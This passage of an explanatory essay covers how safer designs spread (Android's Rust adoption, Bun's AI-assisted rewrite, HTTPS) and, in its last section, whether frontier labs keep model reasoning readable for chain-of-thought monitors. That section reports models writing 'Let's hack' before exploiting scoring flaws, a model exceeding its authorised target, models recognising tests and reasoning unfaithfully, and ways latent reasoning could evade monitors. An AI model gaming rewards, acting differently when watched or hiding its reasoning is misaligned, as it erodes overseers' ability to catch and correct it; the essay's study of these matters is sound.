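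Rust alone doesn't explain the early part of the fall. It made up about 21% of new low-level code in Android 13, released in 2022, and Google was also using more Java and Kotlin. Over the same period, Google added a memory allocator that is harder to attack and did more fuzzing, which means feeding a program random input to make it fail. Google says other projects adopted similar tools without a comparable change. It concludes that the change of language was a major factor, but warns that a correlation doesn't prove this. The comparison with other projects is informal, since they differ from Android in many ways.

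Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million lines for its C and C++ code in the past. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in about five million lines, and engineers caught that flaw before it was publicly released. The faulty code could write past the end of its allotted memory, but Android's hardened allocator would have made an attack cause a crash instead.

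The Rust rate is based on only one case, and attackers have had much less time to search the Rust code, but no plausible correction for these problems would raise it to the old rate. By a standard calculation from one case, the true rate could be as high as 1.1 per million lines, still about 900 times lower than the old one. If attackers had found only a tenth of the flaws so far, the true total would be ten, or 2 per million lines.

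Vander Stoep also reports that Rust speeds up development. Engineers spend about 25% less time reviewing a Rust change than a C++ change, and they undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. He compared changes of similar size by Google's Android developers, many of whom write both languages. However, developers weren't assigned a language at random. If C++ changes more often involve old, tangled parts of the system, they would take longer to review and be undone more often in any language.

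All these figures come from Google, which promotes Rust and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million. Outsiders can count the vulnerabilities in Android's public security bulletins, but only Google can see its review times and cancelled changes.

### Why it is enough to change the new code

Android still contains a great deal of C and C++, and its engineers haven't tried to rewrite most of it. Their approach works because most memory errors are in recent code. Engineers and outside researchers gradually find and fix the errors in older code, so if nobody adds new ones,

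share of errors remaining = e^(−t/T)

where t is the time that has passed and T is the average lifetime of an error. With a lifetime of 2.5 years, which Google used in a simulation, 13.5% of the errors remain after five years. Five-year-old code is then 7.4 times safer than new code. A 2022 study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which would make the older code 3.4 times safer.

Suppose engineers add 400 memory errors a year to a system, and each lasts 2.5 years on average. The system will contain about 1,000 errors at any time. If the engineers start writing most new code in Rust and add only 100 errors a year, the total falls to about 526 after two and a half years and 352 after five, even if they rewrite none of the old code. If they instead rewrote all the code more than five years old and kept writing new code in C++, they would remove only about 135 of the original 1,000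 errors.

This makes the safer design much cheaper to adopt. A firm that had to replace everything at once would pay the whole cost before seeing most of the benefit, and few managers would approve that. Android's managers could try Rust on one component and see whether it worked. But the decline depends on people continuing to look for errors in the old code.

### Obstacles outside Google

Other organisations have measured how many of their errors a safer language would prevent, but few have published results from an actual switch, as Android has. Mozilla, which sponsored Rust's early development, reported in 2019 that 51 of the 69 security bugs ever found in one component of its Firefox browser would have been impossible in Rust. Microsoft said in the same year that memory errors caused about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed.

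The experience of Linux, the operating system core that Android is built on, suggests that people can be a bigger obstacle than the technology. Linux began to accept Rust in 2022, but some of the volunteers who maintain its C code objected that they would have to support a second language or keep their own code compatible with it. One of the leaders of the Rust effort resigned in 2024, blaming "nontechnical nonsense." The objectors' concern about their workload was reasonable. A maintainer who knows C well gives up part of her expertise by switching, and most of the benefit goes to phone users and companies.

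Google's switch to a safer language for its own code can't remove errors from code that other companies supply. TechRadar's *Google patches 129 Android security flaws* (2026) describes a March 2026 security update that fixed a memory error in a graphics component from the chipmaker Qualcomm. The flaw affected 235 types of chip, and attackers were apparently already exploiting it.

### Did government pressure come first?

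Governments have pressed software companies to adopt memory-safe languages, but most of the decline in Android came before they did.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 2019 | The Android team starts to favour memory-safe languages |
| November 2022 | The US National Security Agency (NSA) advises organisations to use them |
| December 2023 | The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners urge software makers to publish plans for moving to them |
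| May 2024 | CISA launches the Secure by Design pledge |
| December 2024 | The EU's Cyber Resilience Act enters into force |
| September 2026 | The Act's reporting duties begin |
| December 2027 | The Act's main duties begin |

About three quarters of the fall between 2019 and 2024 had happened by the end of 2022, only weeks after the NSA issued its advice. Officials seem to have got the evidence from engineers. A security article reposted by Vulners, a vulnerability database, cited Google's 2022 figures in support of what the NSA had just recommended.

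In 2019, no law or official guidance was pushing Google towards a particular language, so the case is good evidence that a firm can adopt a safe design without a legal mandate. Google may have had other outside pressures, such as customers who cared about security and journalists who reported on hacked phones.

Firms that haven't switched may still need outside pressure. The Secure by Design pledge, which 68 companies including Google had signed at its launch, asks companies to work towards seven goals within a year. One goal is a measurable reduction in at least one class of vulnerability, which is more specific than the chemical industry's promise to reduce waste by an unstated amount. But the pledge is voluntary and carries no penalty. Each company also chooses the class of vulnerability, so it could keep writing new code in C++ and reduce a type of flaw other than memory errors.

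The Cyber Resilience Act binds companies that sell products with digital components in the EU, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products. From December 2027, they must also design products to be appropriately secure and release them without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The Act doesn't require a memory-safe language, so manufacturers may try to find and fix errors faster instead. The reporting duty makes failures harder to hide, which should raise the expected cost of insecure designs. The duty is too recent for there to be evidence that it has changed anyone's code.

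### What it cost to move Bun

A firm with a large, error-prone system may not be able to wait for old errors to disappear. Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, had this problem. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, as C does. Users kept running into crashes and memory leaks, even though the team already tested every change for memory errors and fuzzed the software around the clock, running it on automatically generated inputs to find bugs.

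Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that many of these bugs were errors that Rust's compiler would reject or that its automatic clean-up would prevent. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and he estimated that three engineers would need about a year to rewrite them. They couldn't have fixed bugs or added features during that year, so he planned to enforce a stricter coding style instead, even though the engineering case for Rust was clear to him.

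He changed his mind when he tried a pre-release AI model from Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025. The translation took 11 days in May 2026, with up to about 64 copies of the model working at once. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two checked it for mistakes, and another corrected them. The first attempts to compile the new version produced about 16,000 errors, which the copies worked through as a list of tasks. Sumner monitored the process and kept going until the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks.

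At Anthropic's list prices, the rewrite cost around $165,000. Assuming an engineer costs $200,000 a year, doing the work by hand would have cost $600,000 and caused a year's delay. Sumner's team says the new version fixes 128 bugs. After 2,000 repeated builds in one test, it was using 609 megabytes of memory, compared with 6,745 for the old version.

The translation also introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in the two languages but behave differently. In one case, a line both updated a record and checked the result. Rust omits that type of check from the released version, so the update disappeared too. In another, the translation carried over an error that could write past the end of a block of memory, but the Rust version stopped the program instead of corrupting the memory.

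About 4% of the new code is in unsafe blocks, mostly because Bun relies on large libraries written in C and C++. The compiler's guarantees are weaker where Rust code interacts with those libraries. The reviewing copies caught a use-after-free error that the compiler had not flagged, in which Rust freed memory that a C library was still using.

Anthropic sells the model that did the work, so the rewrite was also good advertising for it. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which is some outside confirmation that the result is in use. But a single success, reported by the owner, doesn't establish what a typical rewrite would cost. Bun had an unusually thorough set of tests that didn't depend on the programming language, and many old C systems have no comparable tests. Without them, a team couldn't easily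 tell whether a translation that looks right behaves like the original.

### How most of the web became encrypted

HTTPS is the encrypted version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. It also checks that the visitor has reached the real site. Netscape, an early browser company, introduced it in the mid-1990s, mainly to protect payments and passwords. In 2015, between 55% and 70% of page loads were still unencrypted, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019), an account by the founders of a service created to spread the use of HTTPS.

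To use HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a signed file in which a certificate authority confirms who controls the site's name. In 2015 the five largest commercial authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a basic one. An administrator could spend more than an hour installing it, and had to repeat the work when it expired. But visitors suffered most of the harm from unencrypted pages, since internet providers could track them or insert advertisements. The thesis *How to bring HTTPS to the masses* attributes the slow spread of HTTPS to this combination of technical complexity and poor economic incentives.

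The non-profit certificate authority Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015. It issues certificates for free, without staff approval. Software on a website's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt sends back a random value. The software publishes that value at the site's address, and Let's Encrypt fetches it to confirm that the applicant controls the site, then issues the certificate. Certificates last only 90 days, partly to encourage site owners to automate renewal.

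| Date | What was measured | Share using HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Page loads | 30–45% |
| August 2016 | Page loads in Firefox | 45.5% |
| August 2017 | The 10,000 most popular sites | 60% |
| August 2017 | The next 990,000 sites | 45% |
| 2019 | Page loads in Chrome | 72–95% |

The 2016 figure comes from a talk by Josh Aas, one of the founders, reported in Linux.com's *Let's Encrypt* (2016). The 2017 figures come from *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018).

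The direction of the trend is clear, but counts of sites and page loads can differ greatly because a few popular sites account for most browsing. The share of page loads that use HTTPS also depends on how people browse. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues) gives the example of two people who each search on Google and read the same nine unencrypted pages. One opens each page in a new tab and loads Google only once, so 10% of her page loads use HTTPS. The other returns to Google after each page, so 50% of his do.

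### Free certificates, warnings and search ranking

By January 2019, Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates and had more currently valid certificates than all other authorities combined. But in September 2019, its certificates protected only 3.7% of the new encrypted connections made by users of Firefox's test version. Its direct effect was therefore too small to explain a doubling in the share of encrypted page loads, even if all those sites would otherwise have stayed unencrypted, and many of them would have been encrypted anyway. Among sites that stayed in the top million from 2015 to 2019 and used Let's Encrypt by 2019, 75% had previously used HTTPS with another authority's certificate.

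Let's Encrypt made far more difference to small sites, most of which were new to HTTPS. Mirian and colleagues found that cost and the choice of hosting company were associated with whether a site used HTTPS, while the site's age was a weak predictor. Around 200 hosting companies built Let's Encrypt into their services. Some turned on encryption for all their customers, an engineering decision that could change the design of millions of sites at once. The owner of a small blog with one of these companies didn't have to weigh the merits of HTTPS or even know what it was.

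Browser warnings can't have started the growth in encrypted browsing. Its share on desktop computers rose by more than ten percentage points in 2016, and Chrome and Firefox only began to warn people about entering passwords or card numbers on unencrypted pages in early 2017. Google had announced its warning in September 2016, so some sites may have switched in advance. From July 2018, Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "not secure". HTTPS kept spreading as the warnings grew stronger, but so did free certificates. It is hard to say how much the warnings contributed, because all sites faced them at once and there is no comparison group.

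Google's search engine has favoured HTTPS sites since 2014, although Google called this a very lightweight signal. Most page loads were still unencrypted a year later, so the ranking boost alone was not enough. It may have mattered more alongside other incentives, because companies that depend on search traffic will work hard for even a small advantage.

Some large sites also found that encryption benefited them directly. According to Helme, YouTube reported fewer streaming errors, because the networks carrying its data could no longer alter it. Justia (2017) covered a talk in which the technology site CNET said it had worried that HTTPS would reduce its speed, search ranking and advertising revenue, and that all three had improved. The talk took place at Google's developer conference, and a company that had lost money by switching was unlikely to have spoken there. Still, fear of such problems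 had held sites back, and examples like these helped show that it was exaggerated.

Advertising companies could delay a site that wanted to switch to encryption, much as Qualcomm's code limits Android. Browsers block or warn about unencrypted material on an encrypted page, so a news site whose advertisements still came over HTTP had to wait for those companies to switch too or risk losing revenue.

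### Rules made by browser companies

Chrome's warning worked much like a regulation. It set a standard for millions of site owners who had no say in it, and penalized those who didn't comply. But it came from a private company rather than a legislature, and many site owners weren't software engineers, so it wasn't a professional norm either. Browser companies have this power because site owners can't choose which browser their visitors use.

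Browser makers can also enforce their rules unusually easily. The browser checks every page as it loads, so the chance of a penalty in the adoption condition is close to 100%. Even a mild penalty, such as a grey label that puts off a few customers, can therefore matter more than a large fine that few people receive. New York City, by contrast, has to find the employers that break its hiring law before it can fine them.

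Browser companies could be strict about HTTPS only because it had become cheap for sites to adopt. If Chrome had labelled most of the web "not secure" in 2014, users might have learned to ignore the label, and owners of small sites would have had to spend $178 a year to remove it. The companies tightened their rules in stages as more sites adopted HTTPS. In October 2025, Google announced that it planned to have Chrome ask users for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS, starting in October 2026.

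In 2015, the White House budget office required US federal websites to use HTTPS, but this covered only a small part of the web. Browser rules apply almost everywhere, but site owners can't vote out the people who make them, and Google's interests as an advertising and search company may not always match the public's.

With HTTPS, a browser can check that nobody altered a page on the way, but it cannot check whether the page is honest. Aas and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of phishing sites, which trick people into giving away passwords, now use HTTPS. Some visitors took the browser's padlock to mean that a site was trustworthy, which is one reason browsers shifted from highlighting encrypted sites to warning about unencrypted ones.

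### When merit is enough

Google could measure the benefit of memory-safe languages because each discovered memory error is a distinct event with a date and a cause. Google also bore much of the harm from these errors itself, in emergency fixes, engineers' time and damage to Android's reputation. And it could try the languages with little investment, one new component at a time. Under those conditions, good evidence was enough to persuade Google to change the design of a very large system before any government asked it to.

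Adoption slows when one of the conditions is missing. Sumner saw the benefit of Rust and suffered from the crashes, but he didn't switch until it took less effort. Small websites had little to lose from leaving their visitors unprotected, so getting them to encrypt took free certificates, hosting companies that set up encryption for them, and perhaps browser warnings. In Linux, the maintainers who would do the extra work weren't the people who would benefit most.

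These cases may overstate how much a safer method's merit drives its adoption, since people tend to collect figures on methods that have caught on. Engineers have known for decades how to prove mathematically that some programs are free of certain errors, but very few firms do it, largely because it is expensive.

The lender's team is in a weaker position than Google was, since it can't easily count its wrongful refusals and the applicants bear most of the harm from them. Cheaper tools would help with the remaining condition. If AI agents can rewrite half a million lines of code in 11 days, they could probably build dozens of readable models and test them against the lender's past loans, which would address Rudin's complaint that firms lack people trained to build such models. The team would then know how much accuracy it would lose by using a scorecard, but the lender would still have little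 reason to count the people it wrongly refuses.

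## Does a shared norm hold when it costs performance? Readable reasoning in frontier models

Companies that build large language models adopted one readable design for its performance, without needing to be persuaded. By 2022, researchers had found that a model solves harder problems if it writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and companies then trained their models to reason this way at length. These written steps, called the chain of thought, also helped with safety because they gave engineers a way to see what a model was planning.

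The two benefits may not stay together. If a company finds that its models can work as well, or more cheaply, with less written reasoning, it has to decide how much the readable text is worth. Researchers at competing companies anticipated this and proposed a norm of keeping the reasoning readable. In September 2026, OpenAI released a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

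### Why long reasoning appears as text

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nearly all leading models use an architecture called the transformer, which chooses each token by passing information through a stack of layers, from first to last. The results of a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

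Suppose a model has 100 layers and needs ten of them for each step of reasoning. It can take ten steps, each building on the last, before it has to write something down. A problem that requires 200 such steps would take at least 20 passes through the layers, so the model would have to write down its progress at least 19 times.

On easier problems the model could reason without writing anything down, but it often writes its reasoning out anyway. Korbak and colleagues think monitoring is more reliable when the model has to write out its reasoning to solve the problem than when it only tends to, because a tendency can disappear with further training. Even necessary text could in principle be unintelligible, but models learn from human writing and mostly use words with their ordinary meanings.

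Engineers use a second AI system, called a monitor, to read the chain of thought and flag anything suspicious. Korbak and colleagues report that models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in how a task was scored. But the chain of thought doesn't record all of a model's reasoning, so a harmless-looking one isn't strong evidence that the model is safe, especially if the task was easy enough to do without written reasoning.

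Latent reasoning takes place in the model's internal states, which are long lists of numbers, and never appears as text. Some experimental models feed the numbers from the last layer back in as the next input, so they need no written steps. A looped transformer is a less drastic change. It runs information through the same layers several times before choosing each token and can still write a chain of thought.

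If the 100-layer model ran through its layers four times per token, it could take 40 steps in each pass. The 200-step problem would then need five passes, and the model would have to record its progress four times instead of 19. The architecture therefore sets a minimum for how much reasoning appears as text, while training affects how much more the model writes and how clearly.

Monitorability is the extent to which an observer can learn what a model is doing from its chain of thought. It is a weaker property than the ones Rudin wants for credit models, because the model itself remains a black box. Readable reasoning also doesn't rule out a failure the way Rust's compiler does, since somebody still has to read the text and act on it.

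### How the norm developed

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to protect monitorability by developing standard tests of it, publishing the results in system cards (the reports that accompany new models), and considering those results when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, if monitorability fell during training, a company might go back to an earlier version of the model. Korbak's coauthors included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, who wrote in their own names. One was OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

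They stopped short of asking for a promise. They accepted that a company might reasonably give up a little monitorability for a training method that made a model much better behaved. If a company wanted to use an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought, they suggested that it consider whether to proceed and explain its decision in the system card. (Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the two lead authors, and Jasmine Wang, another author, are the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026.)

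In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (September 2025), Delaney, Guest and Araujo of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, explain why such a norm might fail. They describe another prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer might abandon readable reasoning for fear of losing to a cheaper competitor. They call the cost of keeping reasoning readable the "monitorability tax", and argue that whether a voluntary agreement is enough depends on how large this tax is compared with the benefit to society.

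The monitorability tax is C in the adoption condition. In this invented example, readable reasoning is worth $60 million a year to a company in easier debugging and fewer incidents (B) and $40 million in standing (R).

| What the company would save each year with latent reasoning (C) | Expected penalty needed to keep reasoning readable (pF) |
|---|---|
| $80 million | None |
| $150 million | More than $50 million |
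| $1 billion | More than $900 million |

If switching to latent reasoning were worth $80 million to the company, it would keep the readable design for its own reasons. At $150 million, an agreement among competitors might be enough if much of the gain came from winning their customers. At $1 billion, even a strict national law might fail if developers could move their work abroad, so governments might need an international agreement. Nobody knows the real figure, because no company has confirmed using latent reasoning in a leading model.

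The industry's own version of the norm came on January 27, 2026, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) recommends that developers

- develop and publish tests of monitorability;
- prefer, "all else equal", not to train chains of thought to "look nice";
- prefer, "all else equal", architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until other methods give as much insight into a model; and
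- treat monitorability as a key safety feature when they choose algorithms, data and architectures.

Read literally, "all else equal" means that a company should choose the readable architecture if it performs just as well. The recommendation doesn't cover a company that would lose performance by doing so. The Frontier Model Forum goes further in its last recommendation, giving the example of a developer rejecting a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. But the Forum also warns that other considerations may override several of its recommendations, and it doesn't specify how much capability a developer should give up for a given gain in legibility.

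### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, called the model a "generational leap". On the same day, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

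OpenAI measured this by giving Astra tasks and asking a monitor what Astra had done. In some tests, researchers changed the task slightly, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor had to determine whether the change had affected Astra's answer. In others, it had to identify the steps Astra had taken or judge whether Astra had cheated on a coding problem. The monitor's score rose with correct detections and fell with false alarms. The monitor saw Astra's chain of thought, its actions and answers, or both.

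| What the monitor could see | Astra compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Harder to monitor at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and answers only | Easier to monitor |
| Both | Generally harder to monitor |

Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. It produced shorter chains of thought and left them empty or almost empty more often. When researchers compared chains of thought of similar length, much of the gap closed for longer ones. On a few tests it remained. In one set of health questions, the test's added cue shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like independent reasons. (Astra's final answers did mention the cue more often than its predecessor's had, which is partly why its actions and answers were easier to monitor.)

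The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how well Astra could solve competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. It estimated that Astra could solve half of the problems that take a human 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an almost ninefold increase. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. It found Astra's written reasoning more compressed than before, but still generally understandable.

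This increase may matter more than the shorter text. If a model can solve a 30-minute problem without writing out steps, monitors can no longer assume that reasoning of that difficulty has to appear in writing. The institute tested only mathematics and didn't claim to have measured Astra's overall monitorability.

OpenAI also tested how well models follow instructions about their own chain of thought, such as writing it only in lowercase letters. A model that does this easily has more control over what its reasoning reveals, so engineers can trust the text less, even though the model may never use that control to mislead anyone. When the chain of thought was roughly 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

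### Did a new architecture cause the decline?

Shortly before the release, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a looped transformer. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the site likened the design to one that Geiping and colleagues published in 2025. The machine-learning writer Raschka treats the architecture as a rumour and questions whether looping would hide a model's reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the report.

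In the system card, OpenAI comments only narrowly on architecture, saying it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't account for Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. It is also fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it during training. It was still investigating the cause. Unlike in earlier models, this control grew especially during reinforcement learning, when a model learns by trial and error.

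OpenAI's statement doesn't explain why Astra can do so much more without writing, which would be the most obvious effect of extra loops. OpenAI also found that Astra's control over its text increased along with its ability to work without writing. The published evidence is consistent with a looped architecture, but also with a larger or better-trained model of the usual kind.

Even if a looped architecture were confirmed, we still wouldn't know how much safety OpenAI had given up. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) trained versions of a small language model to answer directly, write out their reasoning, or reason latently. They then trained each version to rely on a hint containing the correct answer, and tested whether monitors could tell when the hint had changed its answer.

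The most consistent monitor was a probe, a small program trained to recognise patterns in the model's internal states. It worked across all types of reasoning, including latent reasoning. A monitor that read the written steps could match it in mathematics, where the working sometimes didn't lead to the stated answer. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that, in this setup, the task and access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was written or latent.

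This is some evidence that engineers could eventually replace the chain of thought with other tools, which the Frontier Model Forum set as the condition for relaxing its preference on architecture. But the model had only about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than leading models have. The researchers looked for one simple behavior and had labelled examples to train the probe on. Engineers at an AI company often won't know what kind of misbehavior to look for, and outsiders usually can't see a model's internals.

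The experiment also gives a small example of the monitorability tax. On school mathematics problems, the version that wrote out its reasoning took more steps than the two latent versions, but it was right 61.9% of the time, while they were right about 56% of the time. If the same were true of large models, companies would have little reason to give up readable text for difficult work, though they might for simple questions that they answer millions of times a day.

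### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed

According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has raised concerns similar to OpenAI's, particularly about its most powerful models, known as Mythos. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its chain of thought than an earlier version, at least with the most effective prompt. Its tests also consistently find some reasoning that doesn't match what the model did, although the results have been improving.

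Google DeepMind described the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models" but still judged the model's reasoning to be legible and informative. After adjusting for length, it found that Argon had no more control over its chain of thought than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Because all three companies reported some difficulty, the cause may be something they share, such as heavier use of reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues had warned in 2025 that such training could make reasoning harder to read, even without a new architecture. But each company uses its own tests, so nobody can tell from these reports whether Astra's decline was unusually large.

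In November 2026, Davies and Bearman published an updated audit of what the three companies disclose. They scored 21 possible indicators from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as how informative each was and whether outsiders could verify it. They then chose one indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. All three companies received the same mark on each indicator.

| Indicator | Question it answers | Disclosure by all three companies |
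|---|---|---|
| Outside access to raw chains of thought and architecture details | Does the model still need to write out its reasoning? | Partial |
| Naturalness | Can people read the text? | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Does the text reflect the actual reasoning? | Partial |
| Detection | How much harmful behavior does the monitor miss? | Partial |
| Uplift | How much does reading the chain of thought help the monitor? | Full |

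Davies and Bearman conclude that no company reports all five indicators, but that doing so is feasible because each indicator has been reported by at least one company. Their judgment of feasibility is somewhat generous, because uplift is the only indicator that any company reports in full. For example, no company publishes the full range of faithfulness tests that the audit calls for. The evidence shows that companies can publish something on every indicator, but not that they would agree to publish everything.

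Architecture details are the hardest to obtain. Davies and Bearman scored them 2 out of 5 for how realistic it is that companies would agree to share them, because they are commercially sensitive. The pair still included these details because a company could keep providing chains of thought that its model no longer needs for difficult reasoning. They left out how much pressure training puts on the reasoning text because outsiders can't check it, even though this pressure is the best-documented cause of misleading reasoning. Two people assigned the original scores and consulted about ten experts, so a different panel might have chosen differently.

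Disclosing uplift in full is useful, but the number is easy to misread. Suppose a monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful acts from actions alone and 85 when it can also read the reasoning, an uplift of 25. For the next model, it catches 70 from actions alone and 80 with the reasoning, so the uplift falls to 10. Part of the fall is good news, because the actions have become more revealing. But even with the reasoning, the monitor now misses 20 harmful acts instead of 15. These numbers are invented but follow the same pattern as Astra's results, so a company should publish the three scores separately.

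### Was the norm broken or too weak to break?

Davies and Bearman think Astra shows that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve monitorability. OpenAI knew what its own tests had found and released the model anyway. Its disclosure attracted a lot of criticism. Gizmodo called the system card "not reassuring", and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked Sam Altman for an assessment of the model's risks.

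Another reading is that OpenAI never broke the norm. Its competitors had agreed to prefer readable architectures only if all else was equal, and OpenAI's account is that all else was not equal. Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and, according to the company, better behaved. OpenAI reports that in one test based on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

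OpenAI also did much of what Korbak and colleagues had asked. It tested Astra's monitorability, published bad results and explained why it had released the model anyway. It extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, for example to run code or browse the web, at what it called significant cost. OpenAI hasn't confirmed a new architecture, so critics can't show that the recommendation on architecture applied.

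One problem with this defence is that the Frontier Model Forum recommended treating monitorability as a key safety feature, which did seem to ask developers to give up some capability for it. OpenAI could reply that the Forum's example concerned a slight gain in capability, and that Astra's gain was large. Neither side can prove its case without an agreed standard for how much capability developers should give up to preserve monitorability.

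The evidence of better behavior also depends partly on being able to read the model's reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra wrote that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. As models write less, researchers will find it harder to tell whether the models have recognised a test. OpenAI was therefore offsetting a loss of monitorability with an improvement in behavior, but that loss also makes the improvement harder to verify.

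On either reading, a norm that applies only when it requires no sacrifice can't preserve a design that has begun to hurt performance. But the two readings suggest different remedies. If OpenAI ignored a clear norm, companies need to face a larger penalty for breaking it. If the norm was too vague to break, they need a definition of how much monitorability they must keep. The definition has to come first, since nobody can penalise a breach they can't identify.

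It's also possible that OpenAI didn't make a deliberate trade. If its engineers don't yet know why the text became less informative, they may have discovered the loss only after training the model. They could still have delayed the release or gone back to an earlier version, but they couldn't have learned how to avoid the problem from a norm about choosing architectures.

Concern for its reputation may have led OpenAI to publish and monitor more than it would have if the rest of the field hadn't cared about readable reasoning. In the system card, OpenAI promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations. It didn't state the limit, so outsiders can't tell when OpenAI has reached it.

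### What the remedies would cost

The easiest remedy is for companies to disclose more voluntarily. Davies and Bearman want all five indicators in every system card, so that outsiders can follow the trend and each company can see whether its rivals are keeping their models' reasoning readable. Companies already run many of the tests, but they would have to agree on common tests before anyone could compare results. A company might also train its models to score well on one test without making them easier to monitor overall, which is why the audit uses several indicators.

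Publishing the chains of thought themselves would be riskier. Competitors could use them to train their own models, and the text sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies might feel pressure to train models to produce presentable reasoning if the public could read it, which would make the text a less accurate record of how the model reasons. Davies and Bearman therefore propose giving access only to qualified outsiders.

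Voluntary disclosure also tends to begin when a company releases a model, after it has spent most of the money. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would start disclosure earlier, while a model is still a prototype and much cheaper to drop than a finished product. The non-profit research group wants companies to report on every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model from six months before.

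The main measurement would be opaque serial depth, which is the longest chain of calculation a model can complete without a readable step. In the example with 100 layers, looping the layers four times quadrupled the depth. A company could report its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, to reveal less about the design. It would also publish a policy on how it weighs performance against monitorability, and let outside experts review its evidence, perhaps every six months.

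Depth measures only what an architecture allows. A model with great depth could still write out its reasoning, and a model could become better at reasoning without text while its depth stayed the same. Redwood Research therefore suggests also comparing how much a model improves without a chain of thought with how much it improves overall. If performance without a chain of thought improved much faster than in the past, the new method would probably be moving reasoning out of the text. This test could have detected a change like Astra's even if Astra's architecture was ordinary.

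Redwood Research accepts that companies would have to share some intellectual property, but thinks the public interest justifies it. Outside experts might not need to see the architecture. They could instead interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. This would protect trade secrets better, but it would depend on employees being willing to contradict their employer.

Outside verification is already happening on a small scale. METR received raw chains of thought from companies in a pilot assessment. Google DeepMind says it may give evaluators access to raw chains of thought. Anthropic says it would generally try to share architectural details that are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that they could easily leak. Davies and Bearman recommend repeating their audit with evaluators who work inside the companies, or through an independent verification organisation.

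Evaluators need enough time to use the access they're given. Apollo had three days to test Astra, and could read its chain of thought for two of them. It couldn't read GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with that of an older model. The UK AI Security Institute didn't finish testing how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent on long tasks with tools. It also found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing in some long simulations. Proper verification would mean delaying releases or letting evaluators start earlier, and a company in a close race might resist either.

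Binding rules could keep a company from gaining an advantage by giving up readable reasoning, if they covered all its serious rivals. Davies and Bearman report that Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind argued in September 2026 for preserving transparent architectures through company commitments or potential regulation. Shah and Dragan would require a developer that moved away from the chain of thought to show that its model was no harder to monitor. Like Rudin's proposed ban on unnecessary black boxes, this puts the burden of proof on the company that wants the less readable design.

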